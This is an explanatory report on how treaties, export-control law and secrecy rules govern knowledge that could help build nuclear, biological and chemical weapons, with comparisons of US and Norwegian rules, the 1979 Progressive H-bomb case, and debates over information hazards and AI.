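# Controls on Knowledge That Could Help Build Weapons of Mass Destruction

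## Knowledge as an enabler of weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Building one requires materials, equipment and the knowledge to use them. Governments have regulated the materials and equipment for decades. For example, a firm generally needs a licence to export parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and officials can refuse if they distrust the buyer. People can acquire the knowledge from journals, degree courses, years of laboratory work, visiting consultants and, recently, conversations with AI systems. Governments control some of these sources but leave others almost entirely unregulated.

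This difference is not obviously justified. If the centrifuge part needs a licence because of what it could help build, should a lecture, a paper, an apprenticeship or an AI answer need one when it serves the same end? If a licence is unsuitable for a lecture, is there a better control?

An enabler is anything, other than the weapon itself, that makes a weapon of mass destruction easier to acquire. Nearly all knowledge that could be an enabler is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, applies the term "dual-use" to "materials, hardware, and knowledge." Because people can misuse almost anything, even a hammer, the study limits the category of concern to innovations that offer more destructive potential than what is already available. That comparison is very important in arguments about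 AI.

A second problem with the term "dual use" is that its definitions differ. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris 2016), a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that US and European export rules treat dual use as a property of the item, while other definitions depend on the user and the setting. Defining dual use by item lets regulators draw up a list, which works well for valves. It works less well for a microbiology course, which is the same whether the student goes on to make vaccines or weapons, so a regulator who wants to tell those two cases apart has to look at the student.

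### The forms knowledge takes

Knowledge can reach a weapons effort in five main forms.

| Form | Who gives it | Who receives it | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | Researchers, publishers, governments | Anyone who looks | No; a retraction leaves the copies in place |
| Formal education | Universities and their lecturers | Enrolled students, known by name | No, but the university can stop a course partway |
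| Hands-on training | A supervisor or skilled colleague | One or a few people at a time | No, though skill fades without practice |
| Expert advice | Consultants, suppliers' engineers, former weapons scientists | A client with a particular problem | No, but the adviser can refuse the next question |
| Software, including AI | Developers and the companies that run it | Account holders, or anyone who downloads a copy | Yes for future use of a hosted service; no for a downloaded copy |

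Unlike physical goods, knowledge cannot be seized after it has been transferred, so controls have to work before or during the transfer. Some forms of transfer leave far more time for this than others. A doctorate takes years, and the university knows who the student is throughout, whereas a paper can spread worldwide in a day and its author will never learn who read it.

AI systems do not fit neatly into the table. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see the user's account, refuse requests and withdraw the service at any time, which gives it more control than any publisher has. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has about as much control over it as an author has over a printed book. In both cases the user gets a reply to their own question, and in that respect the exchange resembles hiring an adviser more than reading.

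Older software raised a milder version of the same problem. Capabilities that are rare enough to control tend to become common. Robert Rosner points out in the preface to Harris's volume that a budget laptop with free modelling software now far outperforms the computers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that built the first atomic bombs.

### What a recipe leaves out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or from a teacher and that is hard to pass on in writing. For example, a bread recipe gives the weights, times and oven temperature, but a beginner who follows it exactly can still bake a hard, dense loaf. The person who wrote the recipe can feel when the dough has been kneaded enough, and adds a little water on a dry day without thinking about it. Most people learn this by working beside a baker who corrects them. Surgery also requires tacit knowledge,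 and mistakes there are more serious, so no hospital lets someone operate after only reading a textbook.

Some of what a bread recipe leaves out, like the feel of the dough, is hard to put into words. The rest is just unwritten, such as that this oven runs hot or that flour takes more water. A patient adviser could supply the unwritten part over the telephone and talk the beginner through what went wrong with the last loaf. How much tacit knowledge hinders a weapons effort therefore depends on how much of it is hard to put into words, and on how good the available advisers are. People who disagree about whether written information is dangerous are often disagreeing about this. If most of the difficulty is in manual skill, a month beside a skilled technician helps a weapons effort more than a shelf of papers, and a censor who focuses on the papers is restricting the less important source of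 help.

### The available levers

Governments, universities, journals and companies have six main ways to intervene:

- Secrecy keeps a finding inside the government or firm that made it. It came naturally to nuclear technology, which began in government weapons programmes. Biology grew up in universities and companies, mostly in the open.
- Licensing makes the holder ask permission before passing on controlled know-how. Export-control law does this, under detailed rules of its own.
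- Screening looks at the student instead of the syllabus. The harshest example concerns North Korea: the UN Security Council (2016) counts among its sanctions "a ban on specialized teaching and training" in disciplines that could help the country's weapons programmes. That year the UN Security Council also clarified that the ban takes in advanced materials science and advanced chemical, mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering, which is a large part of any engineering faculty.
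- Review before publication puts a check between the experiment and the journal. The American Society for Microbiology's journals check manuscripts for security concerns. Denmark and Israel step in earlier, with laws that require approval for certain kinds of dual-use biological research.
- Criminal liability for intent leaves the knowledge alone and punishes the person who uses it, or hands it over, in order to make a weapon.
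- Limits on access restrict who may enter a laboratory, handle a pathogen or use a particular tool, whatever they happen to know. A rule that only vetted scientists may use a given AI model would belong here.

No single control covers every form of knowledge. For example, journal editors do not see what consultants tell their clients, and university admissions offices cannot control who reads professors' papers.

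In practice, governments have mostly controlled physical things rather than knowledge. Harris's *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the same volume, compares 27 kinds of measure across nuclear, biological and information technology, most of which act on materials, equipment and facilities. The exceptions include the review of research and manuscripts, codes of conduct for scientists, and one approach that fits none of the six levers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Nunn-Lugar programme helped to move former weapons scientists into peaceful work, since a salary could make them less likely to sell knowledge that nobody could take away from them.

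### Duties not to help

Most international law on these weapons is in three treaties, in which states accepted limits on themselves and promised not to help others. The oldest is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a device before 1967, undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the remaining parties undertake "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them. Both clauses are broad enough to cover advice and training. The supply rule in Article III is much more specific. It allows exports of nuclear material, and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, only under international inspection. The treaty has no equivalent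 rule for know-how.

Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) likewise commits each party "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons. The list omits terrorist groups, but the parties interpret the article to cover them too. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that it applies to "any recipient whatsoever at the international, national or sub-national levels".

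The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did not need such a fix. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, each party undertakes never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits, and "anyone" includes a terrorist cell or a lone chemist.

None of the three treaties defines "assist". A government that lent out its weapons designers would clearly violate them. It is much harder to argue that a government does so by letting a university teach ordinary chemistry to someone who later misuses it, and that reading would be hard to reconcile with the treaties' promises of peaceful scientific exchange. The duties bind states and apply to professors, journals and AI companies only through national law.

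Resolution 1540 was meant to ensure that such national law exists. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every state, whatever treaties that state has joined. It targets non-state actors, which the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines as people or bodies that pursue activities covered by the resolution without a government's legal authority. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (the resolution does not mention radiological weapons). They must pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons and prohibit attempts to "assist or finance" that work. They must also control "related materials", which the Council defined to include technology.

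How far Resolution 1540 applies to information is less clear than some summaries suggest. Harris writes that it obliges states to keep "materials, equipment, and information" from terrorists. The Security Council's definition is narrower and includes technology only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already covers it. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* makes clear that no state has to adopt any particular list.

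Later resolutions address knowledge more directly but bind states less. In 2009 the Council recognised a need to keep "nuclear material or technical assistance" from terrorists, but it did so in the preamble to Resolution 1887, which creates no duties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, mentions information explicitly but only "encourages" states, "as appropriate", to control intangible transfers of technology and information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction. The paragraph appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016), Calling for Framework to Keep Terrorists* (2016). The Council used "decides" elsewhere in the same resolution, so the softer verb looks deliberate.

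Enforcement is also light. According to the United Nations, the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 does not investigate or prosecute. It collects reports, which 185 states had filed by January 2023, and arranges help for governments that ask. At the 2016 meeting, Brian Finlay, head of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the Council that the committee's nine experts could not hope to keep pace. He gave illicit intangible transfers of technology as one example of how proliferation had changed. International law broadly bans helping with weapons of mass destruction but has very few rules about information itself.

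### States and small groups

Slowing a government and stopping a group of ten people may require different controls, because a control that works against one may have little or no effect on the other.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a weapon that takes more than knowledge to build. A state can build plants, train hundreds of people, send students abroad and keep going for decades after its first failures. Harris judges that a working, deliverable nuclear weapon "requires a dedicated national program", and counted only 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The materials are a large part of the reason. Tucker notes that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult and costly to produce, have few civilian uses and emit radiation that detectors can pick up at a distance. A small group that understood bombs perfectly would still lack the material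 to build one.

Biology lacks that bottleneck. Pathogens occur in nature, reproduce on their own and have many medical uses, so inspectors cannot account for them as they do for plutonium. The difficulty of making a biological weapon therefore depends more on knowledge and skill, and it may still be considerable. Harris thought that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively was much harder than people generally believe.

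The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got further toward weapons of mass destruction than any other terrorist group. In the early 1990s it recruited biologists and chemists from Japanese universities, and it had a great deal of money. According to Tucker, however, its biological attacks injured nobody, and it made far less of the nerve agent sarin than its leader wanted. Its two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 19 people. Having trained scientists allowed the cult to commit a massacre but was not enough to cause a catastrophe. Screening foreign students would not have caught these scientists, because the cult recruited them in Japan.

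Tucker concluded that terrorists were unlikely to exploit cutting-edge technologies, since most groups lack the means and prefer weapons they already know. But Tucker was writing in 2010 and Harris in 2016, before anyone could ask a capable AI system a technical question, and much of the dispute is now about whether their judgements still hold. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, counts AI-enabled risks among the biological threats that a strengthened BWC must cover. A chatbot's refusal does little to hinder a government with its own weapons laboratory, but it could be more of an obstacle to a few amateurs who have no expert to ask. Export licences tend to constrain the government, which has to buy specialised equipment abroad, and may never apply to amateurs who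 buy ordinary supplies in their own country.

### Five positions

Five positions on what to do have serious defenders, and some people hold more than one. The disagreement is largely about facts: how often a lack of knowledge stops a weapons effort, how much AI helps, and whether a secret stays secret once somebody has discovered it.

1. Some findings would help a weapons effort so much that scientists and governments should keep them out of print.
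2. Skill passes from person to person, so governments and universities should screen who receives advanced teaching and training in sensitive fields.
3. Science should stay open, and the law should control dangerous materials and punish what people do with them.
4. AI systems need special controls, because they can offer something close to an expert's help to anyone who asks.
5. AI should face the same test as a library, a search engine or a teacher, which is how much it adds to what a person could already find out.

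## How export controls apply to technical knowledge

Governments already license some technical knowledge, mostly through export control rules that centre on goods. Officials list the equipment and materials that matter for weapons, and require a licence to send abroad either the listed items or the know-how behind them. One reason for controlling know-how, according to the Norwegian foreign ministry's guide for exporters, *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (Utenriksdepartementet, 2025), is that someone who obtains a controlled item may be able to copy parts of it, but someone who knows how to make it can produce any number.

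### From supplier regimes to national law

The lists come mainly from four supplier regimes, which are groups of exporting countries that agree to control the same things:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that could help make a nuclear weapon.
- The Australia Group covers chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that could serve a chemical or biological weapons programme.
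- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with their parts.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of advanced civilian goods, such as sensors, lasers and electronics.

The members of these regimes agree on the lists by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law. The regimes themselves are not treaties and cannot issue licences or punish anyone. The EU merges all four regimes' dual-use lists, plus the chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, into a single list. Norway is outside the EU but adopts the same list as its List II, under the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regulations relating to the export of defence-related products, dual-use items, technology* (2025). In the United States, the Commerce Department is responsible. For instance, *Wassenaar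 Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements*, a rule from the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, revised the US list to match what the Wassenaar members had just agreed.

Reaching consensus on international control lists takes time, so some governments add their own. In November 2024 Norway introduced a List III for know-how and equipment used to make advanced chips and quantum computers. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom have similar lists, according to *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, a web guide from HK-dir, Norway's directorate for higher education.

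### What counts as technology

In export control, "technology" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The Norwegian regulations define it as "specific information necessary for the development, production, or use of goods". It includes technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, and technical assistance, which the shared control lists describe as "instructions, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services". Export law therefore covers tacit knowledge as well as documents. A supervisor who shows a visitor how to build a listed device may be exporting technology, just like an engineer who emails the drawings.

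A second test excludes most of the technology that meets the first. Under the General Technology Note, which appears in the EU, Norwegian and US lists, a licence is necessary only for technology that is "required", meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the item on the list. If a camera is listed because of its very high frame rate, for example, know-how for reaching that rate needs a licence, but know-how for sealing the case against dust doesn't. Nuclear items are an exception. According to staff guidance from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, List II requires a licence for all knowledge related to nuclear materials, plants and equipment, whether or not it is "required".

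The lists also have three standard exceptions. The first covers information in the public domain, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on. Information still qualifies if it is copyrighted, or if getting it requires a fee or registration, as long as anyone can pay or register. The second covers basic scientific research, which is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. The third covers the minimum information needed for a patent application and rarely matters for weapons.

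### The US rules step by step

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most dual-use know-how in the United States. A university or company can work through them in four steps.

1. Find the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code. Underwater acoustic systems, for example, are 6A001, where 6 stands for sensors and lasers and A for equipment.
2. Find the technology entry that goes with it, which has an E in place of the A. For sonar the entries are 6E001 and 6E002. Some technology entries cover development, production and use, while others cover only one or two of these.
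3. Work out which country the recipient counts as belonging to, and whether sending the know-how there would need a licence.
4. Check whether an exclusion takes the information outside the regulations altogether.

The second step depends heavily on the word "use", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". Because of the "and", know-how normally counts only if it covers all six activities, although an entry can single out particular ones. *US export controls on use of equipment and technology* (2022), a paper from HEECA, the UK universities' export-control association, notes that someone who can do only five of the six does not meet the definition. In practice, this lets most students and visitors operate listed instruments without a licence.

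The third step can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology can be released through conversation or by letting someone inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status. It does not regulate hiring, and a foreign student does not need a licence merely to be present in a laboratory. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule by stating that no method of passing on sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side.

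Three exclusions at the fourth step matter most to universities.

Export controls do not apply to published information that anyone can get and share. This includes information in libraries, at open conferences and on public websites. It also includes a manuscript that a researcher submits to a journal for publication, even if the journal rejects it. Some encryption software remains controlled even when published, as do digital files that a machine can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. The gun exception is unusual because it controls files that are already on the open internet. The rationale is that a machine can carry out the instructions with little human skill.

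The second exclusion, for fundamental research, follows a presidential directive from 1985. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may briefly check a draft for patentable ideas or its own trade secrets. If the researchers decide to keep a result confidential, it loses the exclusion. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so controlled know-how that a company gives a laboratory for the research still needs a licence.

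Teaching has its own exclusion, which covers anything a university releases through a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, regardless of the subject or the students' nationality.

The US government had not narrowed the fundamental research exclusion as of 17 August 2026. The text in force that day had not been amended since June 2016, and its central rule matches the one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, dated January 2025. In 2025 the bureau amended the next section of the regulations, on foreign-made products, three times but did not amend this one.

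Pressure to tighten the rules on foreign researchers is much older. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general published "Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology to Foreign Nationals", which recommended changing the "and" in the definition of "use" to "or". With that change, showing a foreign student how to operate a listed instrument could have required a licence. The department asked for comments on the change but withdrew it in May 2006, according to a set of answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The government can also limit what the exclusion covers without amending it. If an agency funds a project on condition that the agency can block publication, the results do not qualify until the researchers have met the condition and are free to publish.

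The Department of Energy controls nuclear know-how under a separate rule, 10 CFR Part 810, "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities". The rule governs technology for producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Its scope is defined by activities, such as helping to design a reactor or an enrichment plant, rather than by a list of goods. The department authorises many kinds of help to listed partner countries in advance. For other countries, and for the most sensitive work anywhere, the Secretary of Energy must approve each case. Like the EAR, Part 810 excludes public information and the results of fundamental research.

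### Norway's 2025 amendment

Norway had been trying for some years to clarify its rules for universities. *Foreslåtte endringer i eksportkontrollforskriften* (Bakken, 2022) presents a foreign ministry plan to regulate "knowledge transfer", under which anyone sharing sensitive knowledge with foreign citizens would have to apply for permission first. The amendment of 13 August 2025 replaced "knowledge" with "technology" and put the definition of technology into the regulations. The ministry says the new definition only clarifies existing law.

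The ministry's guide then uses technology readiness levels to determine what counts as basic research. The levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a finished system in operation. Work at levels 1 and 2 is normally exempt. Work at levels 3 and 4, where researchers test a concept and validate it in the laboratory, needs a case-by-case decision. The basic research exemption does not cover levels 5 to 9, so know-how for listed items at those levels needs a licence unless another exemption applies. The scale appears in the guide but not in the regulations, which simply exempt "basic scientific research".

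Under a new exemption, universities, colleges, health trusts and publicly funded research institutes do not need a licence to share List II or List III technology inside Norway with citizens of NATO countries or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Companies do not get this exemption. The licence requirement never applies to sharing with Norwegian citizens inside Norway, even if they hold a second passport.

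Norway differs most from the United States in how it controls publication. In Norway, a paper containing licensable technology needs a licence before it is published, unless an exemption applies. The ministry insists that export control is not censorship and expects this requirement to affect very few papers. But Norwegian law can treat publishing as an export, as the Netherlands did with an influenza paper in 2012, whereas US law treats the intention to publish as a reason not to control the information. Drawing on Swedish and American estimates, HK-dir expects fewer than 10% of research projects to need a licence application and about 2% to raise real problems.

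### One student under both systems

Suppose a university maps kelp forests with a sonar on the control list. A doctoral student joins from a country outside NATO and the European Economic Area, and both governments require a licence to send sonar technology there. Nobody has reason to suspect a military purpose.

| What the student does | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a taught course in underwater acoustics | No licence, because of the catalogue-course exclusion | No licence, because classroom teaching normally counts as public information |
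| Runs the sonar and reads the results | No licence, because operation is one of six parts of "use" | No licence, for the same reason |
| Studies the manufacturer's confidential design files | Licence, if the files contain "required" know-how | Licence, on the same condition |
| Helps to build a better version of the sonar, which the group will publish in full | No licence for what the group itself works out | Licence likely, because this is development at about level 6 |
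| Publishes the improved design | No licence | Licence, if the paper contains listed know-how that is not yet public |

The two systems agree until the student starts work on the sonar itself. Under US law, the outcome then depends on openness, so an engineering project close to a finished product can still count as fundamental research if the group is free to publish everything. Under Norwegian law, it depends on how mature the work is. The ministry's guide describes a very similar case, in which a foreign guest researcher joins a level 1 soil science project and spends about 20% of the time upgrading a listed device, which is level 6 work. The exemption covers the soil science but not the upgrade, however small a part of the project the upgrade is.

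Each approach has an obvious weakness. The American test makes sense because there is little point in keeping from one student what every government can read in a journal next year, but it gives officials no way to stop researchers from publishing a dangerous result. The Norwegian test gives officials that power over nearly finished devices, but it fits biology less well. An early finding about how a pathogen works would fall at the exempt end of the scale, even though it could be more worrying than a mature piece of equipment.

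The answers also depend on the student's nationality. If the student were Turkish, the Norwegian university would not need a licence, because Turkey is in NATO. The EAR have no equivalent exemption for universities, so the American university would still have to check the rules for Turkey. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom counts as British under the US rules and as Indian under the Norwegian ones.

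A Norwegian case shows how hard these lines can be to draw. In 2019 a professor at NTNU invited four Iranian guest researchers and gave them access to a scanning electron microscope. According to *Dual Use, Double Risk*, an article by the Norwegian law firm Brækhus, a court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison for failing to get a licence. The appeal court acquitted the professor, finding that the exemptions for basic research and public information covered the use of the microscope. Brækhus describes the microscope as dual-use technology under Norwegian law, but HK-dir notes that it is not on List II. It appears instead in Norway's separate sanctions rules on Iran, so whether access requires a licence can depend on who the visitor is.

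### Catch-all controls

Lists can cover only what officials have thought of, so both countries also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items when a weapons use is known or suspected. Section 7 of the Norwegian regulations applies to "any products, technology or services" if the exporter knows or has reason to believe that they may be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Here "technology" includes any technical data or assistance, even if it does not relate to a listed item. The exemption for public information applies to Section 7, but the exemption for basic research does not. A Norwegian professor could therefore in principle need a licence to discuss an early laboratory result with a suspicious visitor, but would not need one to hand over a published paper.

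One of the two kinds of US catch-all control applies to items and technology already subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security interprets "knowledge" of a weapons use to include having reason to know of it. The bureau can also tell an exporter that a particular transaction needs a licence.

Export controls also apply to people. US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone inside the United States, need a licence to "support" certain foreign weapons programmes. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the official online text of the rule, defines support to include "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a programme. For chemical and biological weapons, the licence requirement applies to every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls,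 Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) confirms that the rule applies even when no controlled item changes hands. The regulation makes an exception for published information in its paragraph on advanced chips, but not in its paragraph on weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an American consultant who knowingly coached a foreign bioweapons programme would need a licence even if all the advice came from textbooks.

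Catch-all controls suit knowledge better than lists do, because they depend on what the help is for. But they also depend on the person giving the help knowing or suspecting that purpose. A lecturer who has been deceived about a student's plans may not realise that a licence is needed.

### Email, cloud storage and conversation

Governments can check exports of physical goods at customs. A Norwegian exporter, for example, has to show customs officers a valid licence by the time the customs declaration is submitted. Technical knowledge shared by email or in conversation doesn't pass through customs.

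Norway and the United States have different rules for when a file in the cloud becomes an export. In Norway, the export happens when somebody gives a foreign person permission to read the file, not when the file is uploaded. Whoever gives the permission is the exporter, even if someone else wrote or uploaded the file. Under US rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the password can require the same licence as handing over the file, if the person doing so knows what it will unlock.

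These rules establish who is responsible, but they do not help officials notice violations. Norwegian inspectors can demand documents and enter offices, and exporters must keep records for ten years, but an explanation at a whiteboard may leave no record to inspect. Both governments therefore rely mainly on universities and companies to classify their own know-how and apply for licences. When the Commerce Department requires a "technology control plan" from an applicant, it looks for locked rooms, secure computers, staff screening and training. The applicant must then check that people are following the plan.

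## The case for keeping weapons-relevant findings secret

US export rules don't restrict a result if the researcher intends to publish it, and Norwegian rules exempt most early research. People who hold the first of the five positions think these exemptions are a mistake for a small number of findings. They argue that if a result would greatly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, it should be restricted as soon as it is discovered, no matter who discovered it, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

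### Physicists who stopped publishing

Scientists tried to keep such findings secret before any government required it. In early 1939, weeks after the news that uranium atoms could be split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results on chain reactions because he feared Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring. The Americans saw no point in withholding their results alone, so they published too.

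A second attempt, in 1940, went better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee at the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on uranium. Authors agreed to let the committee delay sensitive ones, and the first papers on plutonium came out only after the war. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement of how well graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurement and got a misleading result. No American paper was available to correct the mistake, and they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project.

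### Born secret

Congress made atomic secrecy compulsory in 1946, although the State Department had published an alternative that March. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed controlling the bomb by controlling its materials internationally. Some scientists also thought secrecy was pointless, and *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript that nine young physicists prepared to show this. But in April a Senate committee added what *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, calls a "draconian secrecy provision" to the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. The Act kept the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on atomic information, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the classification system.

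The provision created a category called "restricted data". Under the 1954 Act, which replaced the first one and is still in force, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category unless the government removes it.

Documents are ordinarily classified when an official decides they are secret, but the definition of restricted data applies as soon as somebody works the information out, even if that person has never seen a government file. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979), a lawyer, pointed out in the newspaper column *‘Born Classified’* that on the government's theory it need not show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. It must still show that whoever disclosed the data had reason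 to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

### The Progressive case

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department answered that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it.

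Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The defendants argued that the information was already public, that other countries had it or could get it, and that readers needed to see how little secrecy did to protect them. The government conceded that some of the facts were public but argued that scattered facts can become dangerous when a knowledgeable person picks out the right ones and puts them together. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, swore in an affidavit that the public literature did not contain the design Morland described.

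In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin agreed with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from "blind alleys". He recalled that a French team in the late 1930s overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and that no other physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

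A "disparity of risk" decided the matter for Warren. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which later courts could repair, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Those papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade publishing them.

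The disparity is real, but Warren's comparison leaves out probability. He weighed the certain loss of one article against the worst outcome that could conceivably follow from printing it. By that reasoning, a court could suppress almost anything remotely connected to nuclear war. His argument requires an estimate of how much the article would have helped, and he found only that it could materially shorten the time some countries would need to build a weapon.

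The injunction lasted less than six months. The defendants learned that the government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and that both had been open to the public in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed everything the government called the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. In the court's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (1979), dated 15 June, he held that an official's error did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them.

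By then other people were working on the same puzzle. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn about published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. In September a small paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter in full. The next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, the Justice Department gave up its case against *The Progressive* and another against a student newspaper in Berkeley. An appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive*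 published Morland's article in November. The Justice Department had warned that it might bring criminal charges, but it never did.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen who works from public sources, or whether public facts can become secret because someone has combined them well. Both questions remain open. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent. That seems generous, since a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and the injunction is gone, although the statute remains intact.

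The rule has no equivalent for biology or chemistry, although the government can order inventors in any field to keep a patent application secret. As early as 1979, the Federation of American Scientists, which asked Warren to send the parties to mediation, suggested that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

### Information hazards

The modern argument is mostly about biology and borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He was writing against what the paper describes as a common presumption in favour of knowledge and its spread. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the kinds he distinguished. A data hazard comes from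 specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because learning that an approach is possible already helps. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous fact that was already public but little noticed.

These categories explain the dispute in the *Progressive* case. The government objected to the ideas in Morland's article and to the way he had selected them from the public record, although the article did not contain the engineering data for a bomb.

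Gregory Lewis and four co-authors applied Bostrom's analysis to the life sciences in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They argued that biosecurity rules mostly protect materials, such as stocks of listed pathogens, while information about those materials increasingly matters more. They recommended that scientists try to foresee hazards before starting the work, ask how much a result would help defenders compared with attackers, and release it in whatever way most favours the defenders. This approach is more flexible than born-secret law because it lets scientists share a result with vaccine developers without making it public.

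Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further and argues that scientists should not look for certain facts at all. He mainly opposes research to identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, whether by altering viruses in the laboratory or by collecting and ranking wild ones. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he reasoned that thousands of people already have the skill to make a known virus but lack reliable knowledge of which one would spread, and that publishing a convincing answer would give it to them. Supporters of this research reply that early identification gives vaccine developers a head start. Esvelt thinks the head start is small, because developers cannot show that a vaccine protects people from a disease that nobody is catching yet.

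The case for secrecy depends largely on Esvelt's estimate of how many people have the skill to produce a virus. If this takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, fewer people can do it and publication is less dangerous.

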